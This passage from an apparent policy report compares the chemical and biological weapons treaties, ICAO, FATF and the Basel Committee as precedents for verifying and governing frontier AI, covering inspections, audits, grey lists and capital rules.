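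On paper, such an inspection is very hard to block. The Council has 12 hours to stop it and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. This means the inspection goes ahead if 11 members do nothing. The accused state can still delay access by negotiating over the site's boundary, and it has up to 108 hours after the team lands before it must let the inspectors inside. In the meantime, they can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

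No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW holds regular exercises to prepare for one. A government that makes a request must give the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state moved the evidence in time, that state gains a clean report. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's military sites. Governments also have less confrontational options, such as asking the Council to obtain an explanation, which the other state must provide within ten days.

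The attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in April 2018 seemed an obvious occasion to request a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described that option as uncharted territory. Members relied on other kinds of investigation instead. Some officials and analysts had warned years earlier that the right to request a challenge inspection would lose its credibility and any power to deter unless a member used it soon.

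### Stockpiles destroyed, and chemical attacks in Syria

The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons, which its inspectors have verified. Members also destroyed 74 of their 97 declared production plants and converted the other 23 to peaceful work. The United States was the last to finish destroying its weapons, on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed. Other members probably found the delay easier to tolerate because inspectors could show that the work was progressing.

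Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War and may miss the next, in 2027, according to the Chinese delegation's account in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

Syria is the most serious known case of a member deceiving the inspectors. It joined in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. An international mission oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But the OPCW could never verify that Syria had declared everything. Under questioning, the government amended its declaration 20 times. When the government fell, 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised were still unresolved.

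Chemical attacks continued throughout this work. An OPCW fact-finding mission identified 20 incidents of likely or confirmed use, 14 of them involving chlorine. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but it is on none of the schedules because industry uses it in huge quantities, so even perfect inspection of listed chemicals would not have kept it from the attackers.

The fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members restored the power to attribute attacks, voting 82 to 24 to give it to the organisation's own staff. By October 2025 the OPCW's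 Investigation and Identification Team had attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State, though it could not punish anyone it named.

In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday (2026), and L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called it largely symbolic. The suspension did not make the government cooperate, and Syria still refused to recognise the identification team.

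This changed only when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW in and promised to help find and destroy whatever remained of the secret programme. In November 2025 the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights, but stated in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that the decision set no precedent. DW reported that the Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision. Although years of inspection had not forced Assad's government to tell the truth, they had produced a detailed list of questions for the new government to answer.

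Russia is a harder test than Syria because it is far more powerful. Britain accuses it of using Novichok, a nerve agent, in an attack in England in 2018, and of using toxic chemicals against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies both. Members did not add Novichok agents to the schedules until 2019. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, November 2026), Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine. OPCW staff can open an investigation only if a government asks, as the director-general reminded the Council in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

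### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 187 members in 2024, almost as many as the chemical treaty, but it created no organisation. Members hold a Review Conference about every five years and decide by consensus. The Implementation Support Unit, which members set up in 2006 with three full-time staff, handles paperwork and helps with meetings. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member has a veto.

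Since 1987, members have also agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Many do not submit them, and nobody has the authority to check the reports against the laboratories.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and then broke it. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other members had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

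In 1991 members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts to study how they could verify the ban. Formal negotiations then produced a draft protocol by 2001. It would have created an organisation and introduced mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that a country could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also feared that inspectors would expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies and details of US defences against biological attack. The negotiations required consensus, so they collapsed.

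Addressing one of these objections makes the other worse, because closer inspections would catch more cheats but expose more secrets. Both objections are stronger in biology than in chemistry. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while someone with a small amount of a microbe can grow more. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a company can clean it between batches. A sample taken by inspectors may itself be the trade secret, since a competitor who obtained a valuable strain could reproduce it.

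The 2022 Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group on compliance, verification and other subjects, and asked it to finish its work preferably by the end of 2025. In September 2025, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. As of 2026 the Convention still has no inspectorate, and its next Review Conference is due by the end of 2027.

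### Lessons for inspecting AI developers

The chemical treaty shows that private companies can accept foreign inspectors as a routine part of business. The inspectors have a narrow question and can often answer it without learning how a product works. American chemical manufacturers also helped design the inspection rules and supported ratification, partly because they would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out.

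An AI agency could borrow much of this procedure. Developers would report training runs above a threshold to their own governments, and inspectors would check a selection of data centres. Under managed access, a developer could keep its code hidden and let inspectors run an agreed test that revealed only whether it had followed the rules. The model's weights would need especially strong protection, as a valuable microbe would, so the American objection of 2001 would also apply to AI.

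Chemical inspectors started with established laboratory methods for identifying the substances they were looking for, but the tests needed to verify an AI treaty are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and found that those most needed for verification are the least developed. Electricity use can reveal a large computing facility, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Software that classifies computing work has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips could be harder to fool, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

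Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and that its absence allowed the Soviet programme to go undetected. The history supports a weaker claim, because the two treaties differed in more than verification. States accepted inspectors for chemical weapons, where inspection was easier, and did so after the Cold War had ended. A government able to hide the work of 50,000 people might also have deceived inspectors, as Syria did with a much smaller programme, although inspectors would at least have had the right to ask about Sverdlovsk.

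The two treaties also offer little evidence of how companies would react to limits on their main business. Few chemical manufacturers wanted to sell nerve agents, so inspections were the main inconvenience the ban caused them. An agreement on frontier AI might restrict the models that developers compete to build, which would give them much more reason to resist it.

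## The International Civil Aviation Organization: common standards and audits of states

Aviation regulators interfere far more with companies' main business than chemical weapons inspectors do, because they can stop a manufacturer from selling an aircraft or an airline from flying it. Companies mostly accept this, partly because an airliner that meets common rules can land almost anywhere. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal, sets those rules. Governments, not ICAO, license airlines and approve aircraft, and ICAO's auditors check how well they do it.

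### The Chicago Convention

In late 1944 the United States invited governments to Chicago to plan for civil aviation after the war. That December, 52 states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which took effect in 1947. Each state keeps full sovereignty over the air above its territory, so foreign airlines need permission to operate there. States also agree to make their rules as uniform as they can, and to recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crew if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. The Convention does not cover military, customs and police aircraft.

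All 193 member states sit in the Assembly, which meets at least once every three years. It elects the Council for three-year terms, with some seats for states of chief importance in air transport, some for those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and the rest for regional balance (Uniting Aviation, *The ICAO Assembly has elected this new Council for a three-year term*). States vote by secret ballot, and a candidate needs a majority of the votes cast.

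ICAO's Council grew from 36 seats to 40 in June 2026. States had signed the amendment in 2016, but it took effect only after Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, according to CAPA's *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026). Ten years is slow, but members of the International Atomic Energy Agency have been trying to enlarge its board for even longer, since 1999.

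Russia lost its Council seat in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. FlightGlobal reported that it received 80 of the 86 votes it needed, while the ten winners of the seats reserved for major aviation states each received 147 to 152. In 2025 it received 87 of the 93 votes it needed, and the Assembly refused its request for another ballot, according to GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*. Ukraine's foreign minister said it did not stand for one of the four new seats in November 2026, according to UNN's *Russia did not even dare to run for the ICAO Council* (2026). Russia is still a member and must follow the Convention.

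Members pay assessed contributions, based mostly on each country's ability to pay and partly on its importance in civil aviation. In 2025 the Assembly also endorsed a fund for voluntary contributions to fill gaps in the budget. ICAO held its first high-level fundraising event that year, and Airbus and Boeing made commitments alongside 13 governments and the European Union, according to Aviation Business Journal's *ICAO's 42nd Assembly Records High Participation, Delivers Clear Mandate*. This may be a slight conflict of interest, because ICAO sets safety rules for the aircraft those two companies sell, although only states vote on the rules.

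### How a missing airliner led to a new standard

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board, and searchers have never found the main wreckage. At the time, airlines had no general duty to track their aircraft across oceans, and ICAO's members wanted a standard that required it.

A panel of experts nominated by states and industry bodies normally drafts such a standard. The Air Navigation Commission, which can now have 21 specialist members, reviews the draft and asks all governments for comments. It then sends a revised text to the Council. After MH370, a special working group worked out what a tracking system should do, and in February 2015 a conference of members backed position reports at least every 15 minutes. The Council adopted the standard that November. It covers large passenger aircraft over oceans where air traffic controllers do not already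 receive reports that often.

The Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, currently 27 of its 40 members. All member states then have at least three months to register disapproval, and the standard fails only if a majority of them, at present 97, do so. A state that does not respond therefore counts as accepting the standard. Under consensus, a single objector could block it.

The tracking standard applied from November 2018, more than four and a half years after the aircraft disappeared. It did not bind airlines directly, because governments have to put ICAO standards into their own law. The European Union had done this in December 2015, with a deadline three years later. But a third of states had not ensured that their airlines had proper systems for controlling flights, including tracking, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous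 Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

### Article 38: depart from the rule, but tell the others

States do not have to follow an ICAO standard, even if they could not block it. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds it impracticable to comply must notify ICAO of how its rules differ, and ICAO informs the other members. When the Council amends a standard, states have 60 days to give this notice. This lets a reluctant state stay in the system without holding up the others, and foreign airlines can find out where its practice differs from the standard.

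This depends on states knowing where their own rules differ from the standards. ICAO found that only a little over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for identifying and notifying these differences. About 80 per cent have trouble identifying the significant ones and publishing them in the national handbook that airlines and pilots consult. Many authorities lack staff who understand the standards well enough to compare them with local rules. If a state has notified no differences, it may be complying fully, or nobody there may have checked. An AI treaty with a similar clause would have the same problem, probably worse, because few governments employ people who can judge whether a developer's safety tests meet a technical standard.

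### Auditing governments

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after accidents had increased in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors have since examined 187 states. They assess a government's ability to supervise aviation in eight areas:

- laws and regulations
- the organisation of the aviation authority
- licensing and training
- aircraft operations
- airworthiness
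- accident investigation
- air navigation services
- airports

Auditors work through a standard list of questions, which numbered 790 in the 2020 edition. They might ask whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors, or whether it follows up the faults it finds at airlines. Each answer is either satisfactory or not, and auditors leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. The result is a score called effective implementation:

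Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers scores 70 per cent. Every question has the same weight, so a gap in the paperwork can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the worldwide average had reached 69 per cent in 2025, up from 62.5 per cent in 2014 among the 159 states with comparable results. In 2024, states averaged 78 per cent for passing aviation laws but only 57 per cent for resolving the safety problems they discover. Staffing is a large part of the difficulty. In 45 per cent of states, the authorities cannot be sure of attracting and keeping enough qualified people, and airlines and other companies often pay more.

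A determined government can improve its score quickly. Nigeria raised its score from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent after a follow-up mission (African Pilot, 2026). Over the past decade, 50 repeat audits of states showed an average improvement of about 21 points, but 39 showed an average decline of about 15.

The scores can also be old. ICAO carried out only 20 audit activities in 2025, and seven more were postponed, according to *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that rate, it would take almost ten years to reach every member once. Results have no expiry date, although the head of the programme wants to explore setting one.

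Auditors can also raise a "significant safety concern" when a state allows an airline or another certificate holder to keep operating without meeting minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. If the government does not correct the problem promptly, ICAO publishes the concern. The concern is a finding about the government's oversight and, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency in the country's airlines or aircraft.

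### Other governments apply the pressure

ICAO cannot ground a country's airlines because of a bad audit, but other governments can restrict or ban them. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards. If an authority fails, the country's airlines can continue their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines, sometimes including every airline that a country has certified. Blacklisting in finance works similarly.

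Thailand experienced this pressure in 2015. ICAO auditors found that its aviation authority had certified airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The American restrictions lasted until 2025. Weak oversight may also hurt a country's airlines beyond the restrictions foreign governments impose, because insurers can charge them more and passengers can book with other carriers.

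Russia had much less to lose than Thailand. In 2022, after Western sanctions, it put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register while they were still registered abroad. The Convention forbids double registration, and ICAO raised a significant safety concern that June. But most Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, which kept flying the aircraft at home and to friendly countries. Other governments had leverage over Thailand because its airlines wanted access to foreign markets, but they no longer had that leverage over Russia.

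### The Boeing 737 MAX: relying on one regulator

When a manufacturer develops a new airliner, its home regulator examines the design and certifies it. Other countries usually accept that certificate after a limited review. This saves them years of duplicate engineering work, but they inherit any mistakes the home regulator made.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. A panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had not known enough about how the software worked.

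An ICAO audit was unlikely to catch the Boeing 737 MAX's design flaw, because auditors check whether a state has a sound process for certifying aircraft and do not re-examine the designs. The United States scored well above the global average in these audits. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. European and Canadian regulators also carried out their own reviews before letting it fly again, so they did not have to rely on the FAA's judgment. Few governments could review a frontier AI model in this way, since most lack both the experts and access to the model.

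### Flight MH17: a ruling against a powerful state

The Council can also settle disputes between members over the Convention. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in 2022. In its first decision on the merits of a dispute between states, the Council found on 12 May 2025 that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

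Russia denied responsibility and appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. Under the Convention, an appeal of this kind suspends the Council's decision until the court rules. If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, the Assembly can suspend its voting rights, but ICAO cannot collect compensation. The Council's members are government representatives, not judges, so a losing state can more easily dismiss a ruling as political. The case did give the victims' governments an official finding, which Russia could have vetoed if they had sought it in the UN Security Council.

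### How much safer flying owes to ICAO

Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author estimated that the risk of death fell from about 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Individual years vary. ICAO (2025) reported that the accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. The rate then fell to 2.2 in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. The figures also depend on which accidents are counted, and IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 51 accidents in 2025, while ICAO recorded 85.

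To show the effect of its audits, ICAO calculated how many fatal accidents there would have been if the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number was much lower. ICAO attributes the improvement to the audits "together with other contributing factors", including better technology.

The comparison cannot separate these causes. Barnett's figures show the risk falling for decades before the audits began in 1999, as engines became more reliable and pilots trained in better simulators. Some improvements did spread through ICAO. In the 1970s, for example, American regulators required devices that warn pilots of approaching terrain, and ICAO standards later extended the requirement to other countries. ICAO probably deserves most credit for spreading such improvements to countries that would have been slow to adopt them alone. Auditors have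 visited nearly every state, so there is no good comparison group for estimating the audits' effect.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force. It would certify jurisdictions instead of AI firms or individual models. A government would earn certification by regulating its developers to an agreed minimum standard. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips.

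A country could also lose its certificate if it did not enforce these bans. Trager and colleagues argue that this would reverse the usual problem with sanctions, which is that each government has a reason to leave the punishment of an offender to others. A government that quietly kept trading with an offender would risk its own access to the market, so states could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

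The plan has some appeal for countries with leading AI developers. Their own regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to copy model weights than under a nuclear-style agency. Governments with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

Import bans would be harder to apply to AI than to airlines. An official can see which country registered an aircraft before it lands, but nobody can tell by looking at a car or a medicine whether engineers used an uncertified model to design it, so customs officers would have to rely on companies' declarations. A ban on goods also wouldn't stop people from downloading publicly available model weights. The trade restrictions might conflict with trade law, which Trager and colleagues discuss in an appendix.

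The minimum standards do not exist yet either. ICAO could build on decades of flying experience and accident investigations, but governments still disagree about which AI risks need common rules. Trager and colleagues' plan depends on enough international agreement, but they hope states could settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. That looks optimistic, given that ICAO's members needed almost ten years to add four Council seats.

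The United States and China would be the hardest countries to refuse to certify. Many businesses abroad would suffer if their governments banned goods made with American or Chinese AI, so those governments would be tempted to certify a weak regulator. The 737 MAX showed that even a respected regulator can rely too heavily on the company it supervises. The proposal also leaves out military AI, just as the Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft, so a government could avoid the organisation's oversight by moving a dangerous project into its armed forces.

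Trager and colleagues suggest that states could begin with a small group and let others join later. Even a small group would need auditors who understand frontier AI, and AI companies can pay such people far more than governments can. The auditors would also have to work much faster than ICAO's, because a country's rules could pass an audit and be out of date a few months later, when its developers released their next models.

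## The Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee: small clubs that set rules for everyone

In finance, private banks apply much of the pressure on countries with weak controls, whereas most of the pressure on countries with poor aviation safety comes from other governments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), based in Paris, sets standards against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone, but banks around the world consult its lists of countries with weak controls. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets rules on how much capital banks need to absorb losses. Both bodies have few members, and most of the countries that follow their rules do not belong to them.

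### A task force without a treaty

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, set up FATF in 1989, mainly to keep drug money out of banks. FATF's work expanded to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and later to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Ministers renewed its mandate for limited periods until April 2019, when they made it open-ended (FATF, 2019).

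FATF's 40 members are 38 countries and territories, including the United States, China and India, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. They meet three times a year and decide by consensus. The organisation is small, with a budget of about €12.9 million and 71 staff in the early 2020s, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*. Members fund the core budget and can add voluntary contributions. Ministers have since promised to increase the core funding, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

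FATF can stay small because national authorities do the expensive work of investigating banks and criminals. It also relies on nine regional bodies, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, which review their own members against the same standards. Together, FATF and these bodies cover more than 200 jurisdictions, some of which, such as Hong Kong, are not states. A country that belongs only to a regional body has promised to follow the standards but has no vote of its own on them.

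### Inside a peer review

FATF's standards consist of 40 recommendations, one of which asks governments to make banks identify their customers. In FATF's peer reviews, which it calls mutual evaluations, assessors grade how well a country's laws meet each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They then judge how well the system works in practice by grading 11 outcomes from "high" to "low" effectiveness. One outcome is whether the authorities prosecute money launderers.

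For Canada's latest review, experts from six FATF members and one regional body spent three weeks in the country in November 2025, held over 80 sessions and interviewed about 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). FATF's members adopted the 400-page report in June 2026. It gives Canada three years to complete 12 priority actions. Canada did well at understanding its risks but less well at prosecuting launderers and recovering their money. Its main anti-laundering law still doesn't cover lawyers.

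The review of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, rated the country highly or substantially effective on nine of the 11 outcomes and fully or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). FATF still placed it under "enhanced follow-up", which means more frequent reporting, while Canada moved to the lighter "regular follow-up".

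One of the main American weaknesses is that shell companies can hide their owners. Congress passed a law in 2021 to make companies disclose their real owners, but its implementing rules exempt companies formed in the United States. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents also lack comprehensive anti-laundering duties. Reviewers can evidently criticise the most powerful member in public, but they cannot make it change its laws.

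### The grey list and the black list

A country with very poor results normally has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to put it on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. A listed government agrees to an action plan with deadlines. Once it has substantially completed the plan, FATF sends a team to check that the reforms are working. Côte d'Ivoire joined the list in October 2024, completed its plan by June 2026 and left the list that October after the team's visit (allAfrica, *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*, 2026).

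Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list at the same meeting, and FATF added no new countries. The grey list in the table consists of the 22 names in the June edition of FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), minus the four that left. The black list is for the most serious cases.

| List after the meeting of October 2026 | Countries and territories | What FATF asks of other countries |
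|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial dealings and apply extra checks |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Apply extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the findings into account when assessing risk |

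FATF has warned that it will consider countermeasures against Myanmar, where criminal gangs run large online fraud operations, if the country makes no further progress by February 2027. Vietnam has the same deadline to speed up its reforms, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

None of the 18 countries and territories on the grey list is a full FATF member. Members can be listed too, as Türkiye was for almost three years and South Africa was until October 2025. But most members are rich countries with the staff to draft laws and prepare for a review.

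### How banks came to do the enforcing

A bank that earns little from customers in a grey-listed country may decide the business is not worth the risk, even though grey-listing does not oblige it to stop dealing with the country or even to apply extra checks to every customer there. Banks are cautious because their own regulators can punish them for missing criminal money. TD Bank, a Canadian bank, paid about 3.1 billion dollars in American penalties after it processed more than 400 million dollars for a laundering network without reporting it in time.

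Governments also pass the lists on to banks. The US Treasury's financial crime unit alerted American institutions to the October changes on the day FATF announced them, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). British law requires extra checks on customers based in any black-listed country, and until 30 June 2026 it required them for grey-listed countries too. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) describes the change, which lets British businesses judge grey-listed countries case by case.

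The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process "unofficial market enforcement". In a 2019 article in the journal *International Organization*, she compared countries that FATF had listed with those it had not, and found that listing made governments more likely to outlaw terrorist financing. The effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance. She argues that banks treat the lists as credible information about risk, and governments then change their laws to protect their access to money. North Korea has little such access to protect because it is already cut off from most foreign banks.

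*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that being on the grey list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The study covered 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for.

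That is a very large effect, and the exact figure should be treated with some caution. When Kida and Paetzold estimated the falls in direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows separately, they got 3.0, 2.9 and 3.6 per cent of GDP, which add up to 9.5. FATF also does not choose countries at random, so investors may already be leaving a badly governed country when FATF lists it, and the statistical controls may not fully account for this. A 2017 study of the black list by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no significant average effect on international bank flows. The evidence that governments respond to the lists is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much money they would lose by ignoring them.

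### More laws, but little criminal money recovered

FATF has changed national laws. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Practice lagged well behind. About half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying who really owns companies, but only 9 per cent were doing it effectively. In the least developed countries, 84 per cent of assessed outcomes had the lowest grade for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

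Ronald Pol, a researcher and former lawyer, estimated in 2020 that anti-laundering policy deprives criminals of less than 0.1 per cent of their income, and that compliance costs businesses and taxpayers more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The United States recovers a larger share, but still little more than 1 per cent. It recovered more than 18 billion dollars in criminal assets between 2021 and 2025, or about 3.6 billion a year, while the US Treasury estimated in 2015 that crime generated about 300 billion dollars a year in the country.

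Estimates of criminal income are rough, and confiscated money is only part of the benefit. Bank records also help convict people of other crimes, and some would-be criminals may give up because they cannot safely spend the proceeds. Nobody has measured this deterrent effect well. Even so, after more than 35 years, supporters of the system should be able to show more than new laws and better grades. AI regulators could face the same difficulty, because reviewers can check whether a country has a safety law much more easily than whether its models are safer.

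### Countries without a vote

Banks sometimes respond to risk by dropping a whole group of customers, which regulators call de-risking. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Somalia had hardly any working banks, so these families had few alternatives. Banks also cut ties with each other. Correspondent banks handle payments on behalf of foreign banks, and researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, found that their number fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Lower profits explain some of the decline, but banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance.

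De-risking can defeat the purpose of the rules by pushing people towards cash and unlicensed dealers. FATF now tells banks not to disrupt aid or remittances. In October 2026 it also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). It has begun inviting a few non-members to its meetings as guests, who can speak but not vote. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand attended in October 2026, following Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica the year before.

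This arrangement would be easier to defend if the members followed their own rules better than everyone else. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 firms in about 180 countries and asked to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich countries, including the United States. The small island havens had faced years of pressure from FATF and other bodies, and had more to lose by ignoring it.

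FATF's members have been tougher on Russia, though for reasons that had little to do with Russia's controls on money laundering. They suspended its membership on 24 February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and renewed the suspension in October 2026. Russia cannot take part in FATF's decisions, but it must still follow the standards and pay its contributions, and it remains a member of the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has asked FATF to blacklist Russia, so far without success. Blacklisting requires consensus, and it would hurt banks and traders in countries that still do business with Russia, including some FATF members.

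### The Basel Committee and bank capital

In 1974 the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left banks in other countries without payments they were owed. Central bank governors from ten leading economies set up the Basel Committee later that year. It now has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. Like FATF, it decides by consensus and has no legal power over governments.

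Its best-known rules concern capital, mainly money from shareholders and past profits that the bank has kept. When borrowers fail to repay, capital absorbs the losses before depositors suffer. The Committee measures whether a bank has enough with a ratio:

Capital ratio (%) = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets × 100

The weights reflect how risky each asset is. Suppose a bank has 100 million dollars each in company loans, mortgages and safe government bonds. Under the first accord, agreed in 1988 and known as Basel I, company loans counted in full, most mortgages counted at half, and the government bonds did not count. The bank's risk-weighted assets would be 150 million dollars, so it would need 12 million in capital to meet the accord's minimum of 8 per cent.

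Small changes to the weights can be worth a lot of money to a bank. If company loans counted at only half their value, the same bank would need 8 million dollars instead of 12 million, and could use the difference to lend more. The second accord, in 2004, let large banks estimate some risks with their own models, which gave them a reason to make those estimates low. Many had too little capital when the financial crisis began in 2007. Basel III, agreed in 2010, required banks to hold more capital of better quality.

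Non-binding accords became law largely because a few countries controlled access to the main financial centres. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules and made clear that they might apply the rules to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks were expanding quickly with little capital, had a strong reason to join a wider agreement, and Basel I followed the next year. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, though most had had no part in writing it.

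### When the large members fall short

Since 2012, teams of supervisors from other member countries have compared each member's regulations with the Basel text and graded them on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". In 2014 they gave the European Union the second-worst grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because an exemption let banks hold less capital against certain derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The EU kept the exemption, and its banks lost no access to foreign markets.

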